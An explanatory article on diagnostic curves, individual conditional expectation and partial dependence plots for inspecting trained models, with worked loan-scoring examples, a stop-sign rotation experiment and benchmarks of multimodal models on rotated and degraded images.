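# Diagnostic curves: inspecting a trained model along one-dimensional changes of its input

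## What is a diagnostic curve?

A diagnostic curve is a graph of a trained model's output as its input changes along a single path. The input might be a loan application in which only the income rises, or a photograph of a road sign that is gradually rotated through 180 degrees. People draw these curves to check whether a model behaves sensibly and to find inputs for which it doesn't. Drawing one requires only running the model on chosen inputs and recording its outputs, so the method works as well on a commercial system with secret code as on a published formula.

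Here, a trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a number *f*(*x*), such as a credit score, a house price, or the probability that a picture contains a stop sign. The input has many features, which are variables such as age or loan amount. A model is a black box if the analyst can query it for outputs but does not use its inner workings, either because they are out of reach or because reading them would not help much, as with the millions of weights in a neural network.

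Such a function can be drawn as a line if it has one feature and as a surface or contour map if it has two, but there is no good way to draw it with more. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, gives this limit as the reason for looking at a model a few variables at a time. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Visualizing Fit and Lack of Fit in Complex Regression Models*, also say that a single graph with an axis for every input is likely to be useful only for two inputs or fewer. A table of the function's values would be too large to fill. With 20 features and ten values for each, it would need 10^20 entries, which would take about three million years at a million queries a second. A diagnostic curve instead shows a one-dimensional slice through the function.

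### One applicant, five incomes

Suppose a lender has trained a model on past loans. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the applicant looks more likely to repay. One applicant earns 40 thousand a year and gets 0.30. An analyst makes five copies of the application, sets the income to 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, leaves everything else alone, and runs each copy through the model. (The numbers are invented.)

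| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Change from the previous income | | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

The anchor point is the input that the curve passes through, usually a real case. Here it is the application as submitted. The path is a one-dimensional route through the space of possible inputs, and in this example only income changes along it. The diagnostic curve is the score plotted against position on the path. If *p*(*t*) is the input at position *t*, the curve is the graph of *f*(*p*(*t*)) against *t*. For the loan, *p*(*t*) is the original application with the income replaced by *t*.

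The score rises from 0.20 at the lowest income to 0.45 at the highest, but it falls by 0.05 twice along the way, once between 30 and 40 thousand and once between 50 and 60 thousand. Each dip is a fifth of the total gain, which is small but not negligible. The dips are worrying because a lender would expect extra income, with all else equal, never to hurt an applicant. The first dip ends at this applicant's actual income of 40 thousand, so the same person earning 30 thousand would have had a better score. The second dip is the same size but may do more harm. If the lender approves everyone who scores 0.50 or more, it would approve this applicant at an income of 50 thousand but reject them at 60 thousand.

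A curve is monotonic if it never falls or if it never rises. The loan curve is not monotonic, but that is not a fault in itself. Friedman fitted a model of income to 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the curve for age peaked at 45 to 54 and then fell. He did not find this surprising, and most readers would not either. The dips in the loan curve are odd only because there was reason, before anyone drew it, to expect a steady rise.

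Test accuracy would probably not have exposed the two dips. Accuracy is the share of past cases held out of training whose outcome the model predicts correctly. Each borrower is in that set once, with one income, so the calculation never compares two scores for the same person at different incomes. It also depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. Raising the score at 40 thousand from 0.30 to 0.40 would remove the first dip, but the decision at that income and the accuracy would stay the same. The second dip does cross the cut-off, but it lowers accuracy only if the test set includes similar people with incomes of about 60 thousand who repaid. It then adds a few errors to many others, with nothing to mark them as having a common cause. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Leqi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation that checking a model's qualitative properties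 means looking beyond metrics such as test accuracy.

### Exact points on one line

Each of the five points is exact. The model would score an application with an income of 30 thousand and these other details at 0.35. The segments that join the points are only a drawing aid. The score could fall to 0.22 at 37 thousand and recover by 40 thousand, and only more queries would show this.

The curve is exact, unlike a local approximation such as LIME, which fits a simple model, usually linear, to the black box's outputs near one case and presents that model as the explanation. A straight line fitted by least squares to the five loan scores rises by 0.065 for every ten thousand of income. This summarizes the trend fairly but misses both dips. However, LIME can cover several features at once, while the income curve covers only one.

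A single line also covers very little of a space with 20 dimensions. Suppose a second applicant differs from the first only in asking for a longer loan, and the five scores are 0.10, 0.25, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.35. Each is 0.10 lower than before, so over these incomes the longer loan lowers the score without changing the effect of income. If the scores were instead 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the dips would be gone, and the effect of income would depend on the length of the loan. When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the two features are said to interact.

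*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) gives the algebra behind this. If income does not interact with any other input, the model has the form *f*(*x*) = *g*(income) + *h*(everything else). Every applicant's curve then has the shape of *g*, and *h* only shifts it up or down. Two curves with different shapes therefore show that the model contains an interaction, but two with the same shape don't rule one out, because a third applicant's curve may have a different shape.

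Interactions of this kind are easy to find in real models. Friedman also trained a model on 13,317 samples of garnet, a mineral, to predict how much titanium each contained from the concentrations of other elements and compounds. Gallium and zirconium were the two most influential inputs. The prediction hardly depended on gallium where zirconium was at its lowest, but depended on it increasingly as zirconium rose. An analyst who picked a garnet poor in zirconium as the anchor point and varied the gallium would get a nearly flat line, and might well wrongly conclude that gallium had little influence on the model's predictions.

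The curve also describes the model, not the person or thing the input represents. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a textbook chapter by Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski, uses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic and the example of Henry, a 47-year-old man who travelled first class. The model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), puts his chance of survival at 0.246. Changing only his class to second lowers the output to 0.054, while changing it to deck crew raises it to 0.454. These are the model's actual outputs, but they do not establish that Henry would have been safer working on deck. According to the chapter, such a claim needs a causal model.

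### Where the idea and its names come from

The practice is much older than the name. John Fox introduced effect displays in 1987 as a way to read regression models whose coefficients were too complicated to interpret directly. His later paper *Effect Displays in R for Generalised Linear Models* describes varying the predictors of interest over their values while fixing the others at typical values, such as the mean or median. The choice of typical values is fairly harmless in these models. The statistician knows from the formula which predictors interact and can draw separate lines for those. Changing the fixed value of any other predictor only raises or lowers the curve, at least on the scale on which the model adds up its terms. With a black box, the analyst has no such formula. The choice of fixed values can change the shape of the curve, and the analyst does not know beforehand whether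 it will.

Ecologists plot the same kind of curve for models that predict where a species lives, and they call it a response curve. Lek and colleagues described a version for neural networks in 1996. According to the software manual page *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network*, one variable runs from its minimum to its maximum while the others are held at a fixed quantile, first all at their minimum, then all at their 20th percentile, and so on up to the maximum. In *The evaluation strip* (2005), Elith, Ferrier and colleagues presented a way to plot response curves for software that produced little besides maps. They inserted an artificial strip into the map data, ran the model on the whole map, then clipped out the strip and plotted the responses along it. They wanted ecologists to be able to judge whether a model's responses made ecological sense before trusting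 its maps.

A single curve, drawn with every other variable at its average, can still hide problems in the model. Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, therefore drew many curves for each variable, setting the others to different combinations of their minimum, maximum, mean, median and quartiles. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their model of black grouse in Switzerland had six predictors, so six settings for each of the other five gave 7,776 possible curves for a single variable, and they plotted a sample of 150.

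In machine learning, the usual starting point is Friedman's 2001 paper, which introduced partial dependence, the average of such curves over many cases. Friedman also suggested, as "an additional diagnostic", computing the curve for a few randomly chosen cases and comparing the results with the average. Goldstein and colleagues developed this suggestion into the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows one curve for every case in the data, with a dot at the case's actual position. They cited a method for neural networks, published by Plate and colleagues in 2000, as the closest earlier work. Biecek and others later used the single curve under the name ceteris-paribus profile, from the Latin for "other things equal". *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses such curves to compare models. For the same day's bicycle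 rentals, the temperature curve is a straight line under a linear model, a single jump under a decision tree, and a smoother rise that levels off at high temperatures under a random forest.

The phrase "diagnostic curves" dates from December 2019, when Inouye and colleagues circulated *Diagnostic Curves for Black Box Models*, which was published in 2020 as *Automated Dependence Plots*. They objected that users had to sort through existing plots by hand to find the interesting ones, and that each plot usually followed a single feature. Their method automates the selection and allows paths in other directions.

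ICE curves, ceteris-paribus profiles and what-if plots are the same thing under different names. Each shows the model's output for one case as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed, so each is a diagnostic curve whose path runs along a single feature. An ICE plot is a collection of ICE curves on one pair of axes, as Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) also define it in *midr*. Lek's profiles and the simplest effect displays use the same calculation, with a made-up typical case as the anchor point.

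Partial dependence differs from a diagnostic curve, though people use the term loosely. Zurell and colleagues describe partial dependence plots as holding the other features at their average values, whereas Friedman's definition averages the model's outputs and leaves the other features at their observed values. The two versions have the same shape if the plotted feature doesn't interact with any others, but can otherwise differ greatly.

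"Diagnostic curve" is the broadest of the terms because the path need not follow a single feature. For example, rotating the photograph of the road sign changes thousands of pixel values at every step but still produces one curve.

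## How is a path through the input space chosen and drawn?

The loan curve followed the simplest kind of path, on which one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. If *x*₀ is the anchor point and *e* is a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the changing feature, the path is *p*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *te*. For the applicant who earns 40 thousand, *t* = 10 gives the same application with an income of 50 thousand. Inouye and colleagues add three more kinds of path: straight lines that change several features together, lines through the internal space of a model that generates inputs, and transformations applied by degrees, such as rotation or blur.

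### Changing several features together

A straight line through several features is *p*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *tv*, where *v* lists how fast each feature changes. Such a line can expose behaviour that no single-feature curve shows. Suppose a model scores loans as 0.5 + 0.1*ab*, where *a* is the applicant's income above 40 thousand, in tens of thousands, and *b* is the length of the loan beyond three years, in years. The anchor applicant earns 40 thousand and wants a three-year loan, so *a* and *b* are both 0. If only the income or only the length changes, *ab* stays at 0 and the score stays at 0.5. But if both rise so that *a* = *b* = *t*, the score is 0.5 + 0.1*t*².

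| *t* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Loan length (years) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the income rises while the length falls, the curve turns upside down, rising from 0.1 to 0.5 and falling back to 0.1. An analyst who had only the two flat single-feature curves would conclude that neither feature mattered. The example is extreme because the anchor is exactly where both effects vanish, but the zirconium-poor garnets showed a milder version of the same problem.

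Inouye and colleagues end the line in each direction as soon as any feature reaches its smallest or largest value in the training data, and they can shorten it further to keep the inputs realistic. If incomes in the data run from 10 to 100 thousand and loans from one to five years, the incomes alone would allow *t* to run from −3 to 6, but the loan lengths limit it to −2 to 2. Inouye and colleagues then rescale *t* so that every path runs from 0 to 1, which puts this applicant at 0.5.

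Changing more features makes the plot harder to read, because the horizontal axis needs a scale for each one. One of their figures shows both the length of the loan and the applicant's age along the bottom. They allow at most three numeric features to change. Even with this limit, the seven numeric features in their German loan data give 21 pairs and 35 triples, each with infinitely many directions.

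The choice of units matters when a path changes more than one feature. With a single feature, a change of units would only relabel the axis. Suppose *v* raises age and income by one unit each. If income is measured in dollars, a path that adds 30 years of age adds only $30 of income, so the curve is in effect the one for age alone. If income is measured in thousands of dollars, the same *v* adds $30,000 over those 30 years.

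The usual remedy is to rescale the features first, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and 24 thousand dollars for income, equal steps in the rescaled features change income by two thousand dollars per year of age. Dividing by the full range is also common. If ages span 60 years and incomes span 600 thousand dollars, the rate becomes ten thousand dollars per year, because a few very high incomes stretch the range. Rescaling makes the result independent of the units, but the analyst still has to choose a scale. Stating the rate in ordinary units next to the plot helps readers judge whether the combination of changes makes sense.

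### Grids, steps and categories

On any of these paths, as with the five loan scores, the queries can miss a dip that lies between them. Suppose the loan score drops only for incomes within a band two thousand wide. A grid of queries spaced ten thousand apart, with a random starting point, has a one-in-five chance of landing in the band. To be sure of hitting it, the analyst needs a spacing of two thousand or less, which means at least 21 queries between 20 and 60 thousand instead of five. The width of a dip isn't known in advance, so a practical check is to double the number of points and see whether the curve changes, though this can still miss a narrow dip.

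A decision tree tests its inputs against thresholds, such as whether income is above 43,500, and its output can change only where the result of a test changes. The curve for a tree-based model is therefore a series of flat steps, and joining the query points with sloping lines shows a gradual change that the model does not have. If the outputs at two neighbouring query points differ because of a single jump, the analyst can locate it by repeatedly querying the midpoint. Ten extra queries narrow a gap of 10,000 to less than 10. A random forest averages many trees, so its curve has many small steps and can look smooth at a coarse scale.

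Some features have no order. A credit history might be "critical account" or "all credits paid back", and there is no reason to put one to the left of the other or to draw a line between them. A plot of separate points or bars avoids suggesting an order. In the German loan data, 13 of the 20 features are of this kind, so leaving them out would miss a lot.

Inouye and colleagues pair a numeric path with at most one switch of category. In their main example, the credit history changes once, from "critical account" to "all credits paid back", and stays fixed while the loan's length and the applicant's age vary along the axis. The switch shifts the curve down, so the curve no longer passes through the applicant's actual score. At the applicant's own length and age, the gap between the score and the curve is the effect of the switch alone. Elsewhere the curve mixes the effect of the switch with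 that of the two numeric features, and separating them would require a second curve with the original category.

### Straight lines in a latent space

Straight lines suit tables of named features, but they work badly on images. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values. A straight line from a handwritten 1 to a handwritten 3 blends these values pixel by pixel, so the halfway image shows both digits faintly overlaid, which nobody would write.

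A generative model, which is trained to produce realistic inputs, gives a better path. It turns a (usually short) list of numbers *z* into an input *G*(*z*), and the set of all such lists is its latent space. The analyst moves *z* along a straight line and feeds each generated input to the model under inspection, so the curve is *f*(*G*(*z*₀ + *tv*)).

For example, suppose the realistic inputs are the points on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, and *G*(*z*) = (cos *z*, sin *z*). The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5), which is only about 0.7 from the origin and so is not a realistic input. A straight path in the latent space, from *z* = 0° to *z* = 90°, follows the circle between the same two points. Its midpoint, *z* = 45°, gives about (0.71, 0.71), which is a realistic input.

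To anchor such a path at a real image, the analyst needs the *z*₀ that would have produced it. A variational autoencoder, a common generative model, includes a second network that estimates *z*₀ from the image. The estimate is imperfect, so *G*(*z*₀) resembles the original but does not match it exactly, and the curve may not pass through the model's output for the real image. Plotting that output as a separate dot shows how far the curve is from it. Normalizing flows, generative models built from reversible steps, recover the image exactly.

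Directions in a latent space usually have no names, and equal steps along them may not change the image by equal amounts. So a row of generated images under the axis is more useful than numeric labels.

### Graded transformations

The fourth family uses changes that people already understand. A transformation has a strength *s* between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the input unchanged. In an example from Inouye and colleagues, *s* = 1 rotates an image by 180 degrees. If *R* rotates an image and *B* blurs it, the path that does both is *p*(*t*) = *B*(*R*(*x*₀, *s*₁*t*), *s*₂*t*), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ set the relative strength of each. They also mention adding white noise to a recording and using a neural network to change the style of a picture. They recommend transformations or latent lines for data such as images and speech, whose raw features mean little by themselves, and straight lines that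 change few features for data whose features have a clear meaning.

The order of the transformations can change the result. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One transformation brightens it by 0.3, and another raises the contrast by doubling its distance from 0.5. Brightening first gives 0.7 and then 0.9. Raising the contrast first gives 0.3 and then 0.6. Five transformations have 120 possible orders, and the analyst must fix one of them to use the formula.

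Units are a problem here too, because somebody has to decide how much blur equals half a turn. Inouye and colleagues require the squares of the shares to add up to 1, so rotation alone can reach 180 degrees, but an equal mix of rotation and blur stops at about 127 degrees. If a model fails on a tilted image but works again when the image is nearly upside down, the mixed path ends before the model works again.

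### A stop sign turned upside down

Such a recovery occurred in the traffic-sign experiment by Inouye and colleagues. They trained a convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images, on a standard set of German traffic signs, and it classified 97% of the test images correctly. They then considered five transformations of a stop sign (rotation, blur, brightening, loss of colour and higher contrast) and looked for the combinations along which the network's output was most sensitive, least sensitive and least monotonic.

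The most sensitive path changed contrast and brightness together. This is unsurprising and hardly a fault, because the path gradually removes almost everything that identifies the sign. The least sensitive path changed colour saturation and contrast, and Inouye and colleagues took this as evidence that the network ignored colour. That is plausible for stop signs, which have a distinctive shape, but higher contrast might have made up for some of the lost colour. A curve for colour alone would be better evidence.

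Plain rotation was the least monotonic path. The network failed when the sign was partly turned and recognized it again when it was almost upside down. Inouye and colleagues suggest that the network relied on a white horizontal region rather than the letters "STOP". The sign's geometry is consistent with this explanation. An octagon looks the same after every eighth of a turn, so its outline is unchanged at both 90 and 180 degrees. The white band of lettering is vertical at 90 degrees and horizontal again at 180, although the letters are then upside down. The curve cannot confirm the explanation, but replacing the letters with a plain white bar would test it.

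The 97% accuracy did not reveal this behaviour because the training data contained no rotated signs. A person would still recognize the sign at any angle, so the fault is the failure in the middle, not the recovery. A rotation curve need not be monotonic, though. A full turn returns the image to its starting position, so a curve over 360 degrees can be monotonic only if it is flat.

### When the right answer changes along the path

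A path can turn one input into another. For example, a straight line through the latent space of a generative model trained to generate handwritten digits can start at a 1 and end at a 3.

The right answer changes along this path, unlike when a stop sign is rotated. If the plotted output is the probability that the image shows a 1, it should fall, and a flat curve would be a bad result. A useful check is whether the probability falls where people stop seeing a 1. This requires people to label the images along the path, and some images may have no right answer because they look as much like one digit as another. The generative model may also draw a shape that is not a digit at all, in which case an odd output from the classifier is little evidence of how it handles real handwriting.

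The correct answer can also change along paths from the other families. Half a turn makes a right-pointing arrow point left and turns a 6 into a 9, and enough blur leaves an image with no correct answer. Before calling a rise or fall in the curve an error, the analyst has to know what the correct curve would look like, which for images usually means looking at them.

### Earlier work on objects in strange poses

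*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) varied the pose of objects before the 2019 paper did. It used a 3D renderer, a program that makes a picture from a digital model of an object. The 30 objects were related to traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and each pose was described by six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The renderer has the same role as *G* in a latent path, except that each number describes a known property of the pose.

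The network under test, Inception-v3, correctly classified 83% of renderings from angles common in its training data. In random poses, its accuracy on the median object was only 3.09%. To test one number at a time, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and tried 100 random new values for each of the six numbers that define a pose, keeping the other five fixed.

| What changed | New values misclassified (median) | Smallest change that caused an error (median) |
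|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of apparent size |
| Turning left or right (yaw) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Tipping forwards or back (pitch) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.17° |

These summaries do not preserve the shape of each curve, so they cannot show whether the network's answer became correct again further along, as it did with the stop sign. The smallest changes found to cause an error are also upper limits, because with 100 random angles the nearest one is on average about two degrees from the start, and errors caused by smaller changes would be missed. But some starting poses were probably only just recognizable to the network, which makes small changes look more damaging.

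The 3% figure also needs care because the random poses included objects far from the camera, where they look tiny, and the correct answers clustered at short distances. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure rate of 14.5% for a newer network, EfficientNet, on randomly rotated objects, compared with about 97% in the earlier study. Presumably the better network explains some of the difference, and the greater distances in the earlier study explain some of the rest.

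Ollikka and colleagues then gave people and models a choice between two names for each object. With unlimited time, people named 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that takes both text and images, scored 97.7%, and the best network built only for vision scored 70.1%. Guessing would score about 50%. The test was especially hard for networks because nearly half of the rotated images had been chosen because EfficientNet failed on them. On the rest, the best vision network scored 82%, still well below people. Gemini was an exception at the time, as the GPT-4 and Claude models they tested also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

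### Multimodal models under rotation

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested six multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on pairs of images of familiar objects. Each pair contained an original and a version turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the models had to choose the object's name from a list of seven. Accuracy was between 94.5% and 100% on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Because the models also saw the upright original, this is weaker evidence that they tolerate rotation than the accuracy alone suggests.

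The models did worse when Qiu and colleagues asked whether rotating the first image could produce the second. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5% of the photograph pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.7%. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, their scores were 76% and 77%. Guessing gives 50%. The decline is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' view that the models rely on recognizing what an image shows.

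A path can introduce clues of its own. Turning a photograph by 45 degrees, for example, leaves empty corners, which their software filled with white. The filling is invisible on a white page of characters but obvious on a photograph, so they used only quarter turns for the main comparison. In a separate run with angles from 10 to 90 degrees, the open model Qwen3-VL-30B was 82% accurate on photographs, compared with 65% for quarter and half turns. The white corners may have given the rotation away, although the smaller angles may also have been easier.

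Naming the angle is even harder. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models which of four rotations had been applied to a photograph, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers on 50 photographs, with angles measured counter-clockwise.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
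| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The dip at 90 degrees and the partial recovery at 180 resemble the stop-sign curve, but in this task the correct answer changes with every rotation. A model can therefore score well at 0 degrees by answering "upright" whenever it is unsure. Niu and colleagues found that most of the difficulty was in telling 90 from 270 degrees. The test also used only four angles, so the results don't show how a model would handle a photograph tilted by 30 degrees.

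*Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) used finer angles and tested 12 multimodal models on objects seen from two or more views. The strongest models detected almost perfectly that an object had turned. But when asked for the exact angle, the models gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 91.8% to 100% of their answers. If a model gives only those three answers, a plot of its answers against the true angle can have only three levels, however smoothly the object turns. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal values recovered the coarse rotation better than the models' own answers did, so a flat stretch on such a plot does not mean that the model has no information about the angle.

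### Blur, cropping and the meaning of "more"

The position on a rotation path is a measurable angle, but for many other changes it is a severity level that somebody has chosen. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open multimodal models on 42 kinds of image change, each at low, middle and high severity. On a set of general questions about images, low-severity glass blur, which distorts an image as if seen through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points across nine models. A high-severity reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points. Glass blur also reduced accuracy most at low severity and least at high severity.

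This may be a real oddity in how the models process images. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models depend on fine spatial structure, since most of them process an image in small patches. But the three levels could also be in the wrong order for the models, even if the order looks right to people. Changing the severity scale changes the shape of the curve even when the model stays the same.

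Flipping images upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest severity. Some of that loss may come from the scoring, which used the original answers even though a question about which object is above another has a different answer after the flip.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, cut away more and more of the images in science and mathematics questions, and several models temporarily improved at middle levels of cropping. They suggest that the missing regions had been distracting, but the results are too uneven to put much weight on this. On one set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with the original images and an average of 13.6% with parts of them missing. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would usually score above 0%, which suggests a problem with the form of the answers, although Rehman and Shafique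 reject an error in their implementation as the explanation. The other models' scores on the original images are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests a set of only 46 questions, where one extra correct answer would raise a curve by more than two percentage points.

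## What does an average of many curves show, and what does it hide?

A lender with 10,000 past applicants could draw 10,000 income curves, which is far too many to read one by one. The usual summary is partial dependence, the average of the ICE curves for one feature. Let *f*(*t*, *c*ᵢ) be the model's output for case *i* when the feature has the value *t* and the other features, *c*ᵢ, keep their own values. With *n* cases, the partial dependence at *t* is

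PD(*t*) = [*f*(*t*, *c*₁) + *f*(*t*, *c*₂) + … + *f*(*t*, *c*ₙ)] / *n*

The average over the *n* cases in the data is an estimate of the average over the population. Goldstein and colleagues write the population average as the expected value of *f*(*t*, *C*), where *C* stands for the other features of a case drawn at random from the population.

### Averaging three loan curves

To compute the average curve for income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to 20 thousand, runs the model on all of them and takes the mean score, then repeats this at 30 thousand and so on. The table shows this for three applicants. The first is the applicant from the opening example, whose score dips twice. The second wants a longer loan, and the third is new.

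| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second applicant | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Third applicant | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The average rises at every step, so it shows neither dip. Between 30 and 40 thousand, for example, the first applicant's curve falls by 0.05 while the other two rise by 0.10 each, so the average rises by 0.05.

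The average still shows that these three people would score 0.45 on average if each earned 50 thousand and nothing else about them changed. If income does not interact with the other features, the individual curves and their average all have the same shape, so the average also describes each person well. But the three curves in the table have different shapes, and the average matches none of them.

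Averaging the outputs is often better than drawing one curve for an average case. Suppose *f* = *x*₁*x*₂², where *x*₂ is −1 for half the cases and +1 for the other half. Every ICE curve for *x*₁ has a slope of 1, and so does the partial dependence curve. But the average of *x*₂ is 0, a value that no case has, and a curve drawn with *x*₂ = 0 is flat.

### The cost in queries

Computing partial dependence for *n* cases and *k* values of the feature takes *nk* queries. With 1,000 applicants and 20 incomes, that is 20,000 queries, and repeating this for 20 features takes 400,000. A random sample of cases is usually enough. If the scores at a given income have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 1,000 random applicants has a standard error of only about 0.006.

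Computing exact averages over large data sets used to be slow, but it is now fast for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) tested a new algorithm on 472,432 card transactions with 397 features. With five values per feature, the direct method would need about 940 million predictions. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, took 58.5 minutes, and the new algorithm took 14.5 seconds. With 100 values, they estimated that scikit-learn would take 19 hours, and the new algorithm took 14.8 seconds. FastPD, the best earlier method, took 99 seconds in both cases.

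The method is fast because it uses the structure of the trees. The leaf a case reaches depends only on the results of the tests on its path, so the program can count the cases with each pattern of results once and reuse the counts for every value on the plot. Its running time is therefore the sum of one part that grows with the number of cases and another that grows with the number of values, whereas the direct method's running time grows with the product of the two. The method can't be used on a black box, because it needs access to the trees.

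Wettenstein and colleagues also use the trees to choose where to place the points. The average can change only at a threshold that some tree applies to the feature, so one point per threshold gives the whole curve. For the transaction amount this took 66 points, while 100 evenly spaced points still missed some of the jumps. They recommend such plots for checking monotonicity. The plots are reliable for checking the average, but they show no more about individual cases than any other average does. The same thresholds would also give the exact ICE curve of a single case, with about 66 queries.

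### Opposite slopes

Averaging can remove an effect altogether. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₂ is again −1 for half the cases and +1 for the rest. The ICE curve for *x*₁ is a line with slope 1 when *x*₂ = 1 and slope −1 when *x*₂ = −1. When *x*₁ is set to *t*, half the outputs are *t* and half are −*t*, so the partial dependence is 0 everywhere, even though *x*₁ affects the output in every case.

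If 60% of the cases had *x*₂ = 1, the average would have a slope of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which would suggest a weak positive effect, although no case has a weak effect and 40% have a negative one. The average's slope depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model, so the same model can give a rising average on one bank's customers and a falling one on another's.

Goldstein and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a model of a clinical trial that compared cognitive therapy with paroxetine, an antidepressant, in 156 patients. The model predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, but for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients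 and with the drug for unmarried ones.

A flexible model with 37 background variables and only 156 patients can easily learn such a pattern from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore generated 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, fitted the same kind of model to each, and placed the real plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer who can't tell the plots apart has a one-in-twenty chance of picking the real one. Goldstein and colleagues considered the real plot clearly identifiable. The same test on acidity (pH) in a model of wine quality gave much weaker evidence, because some artificial plots looked much like the real one.

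*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that differences between patients' curves may come from noise, overfitting or limited data. This matters a great deal to a doctor choosing treatments for individual patients, but less to someone checking the model, because a model that has learned a false pattern will still apply it to the next patient.

### Monotonic averages and monotonic curves

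If no applicant's score falls when income goes from *s* to *t*, then every term in the sum is at least as large at *t* as at *s*, so the average cannot fall either. Therefore, if the average does fall between two incomes, at least one applicant's score falls between them, which refutes the claim that extra income never lowers anyone's score.

The shape of an average curve doesn't show whether the individual curves are monotonic. In the table below, the scores of C and D both change direction, but their average rises in a straight line. A's score never rises and B's never falls, so both curves are monotonic, but their average falls and then rises.

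| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average of A and B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average of C and D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Knowing whether an average curve is monotonic or changes direction does not tell us whether any single curve does the same.

An average over many cases can hide a serious fault that affects a small share of them. Suppose the model's output falls by 0.30 for 5% of applicants when their income rises from 50 to 60 thousand, which would be enough to turn many approvals into rejections. The average still rises if the output for each of the other 95% rises by as little as 0.016.

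In three models trained on the German loan data, Inouye and colleagues found single-applicant curves that were not monotonic. Their partial dependence plots of the same models did not make this apparent. But they had chosen the single curves for being the least monotonic and the averaged curves for varying the most, so some of the contrast comes from that selection. We can't tell from their comparison how much comes from averaging.

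### Plots that keep the curves apart

The simplest remedy is to draw the individual curves along with the average. An ICE plot shows every curve, but it soon becomes hard to read. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem and illustrates it with a model whose ICE curves bend up for some cases and down for others, with an average near zero. The plot makes it obvious that the average is misleading, but it doesn't show which other feature makes the curves differ.

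Colouring the individual curves by a second feature can reveal differences that the average hides. Goldstein and colleagues modelled house prices in the Boston area and plotted the predicted price against the age of the homes. The average curve was nearly flat. When they coloured the curves by number of rooms, they saw that the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in districts with smaller ones. The analyst must first guess which feature to colour by, and with 20 features there are 19 candidates for each plot.

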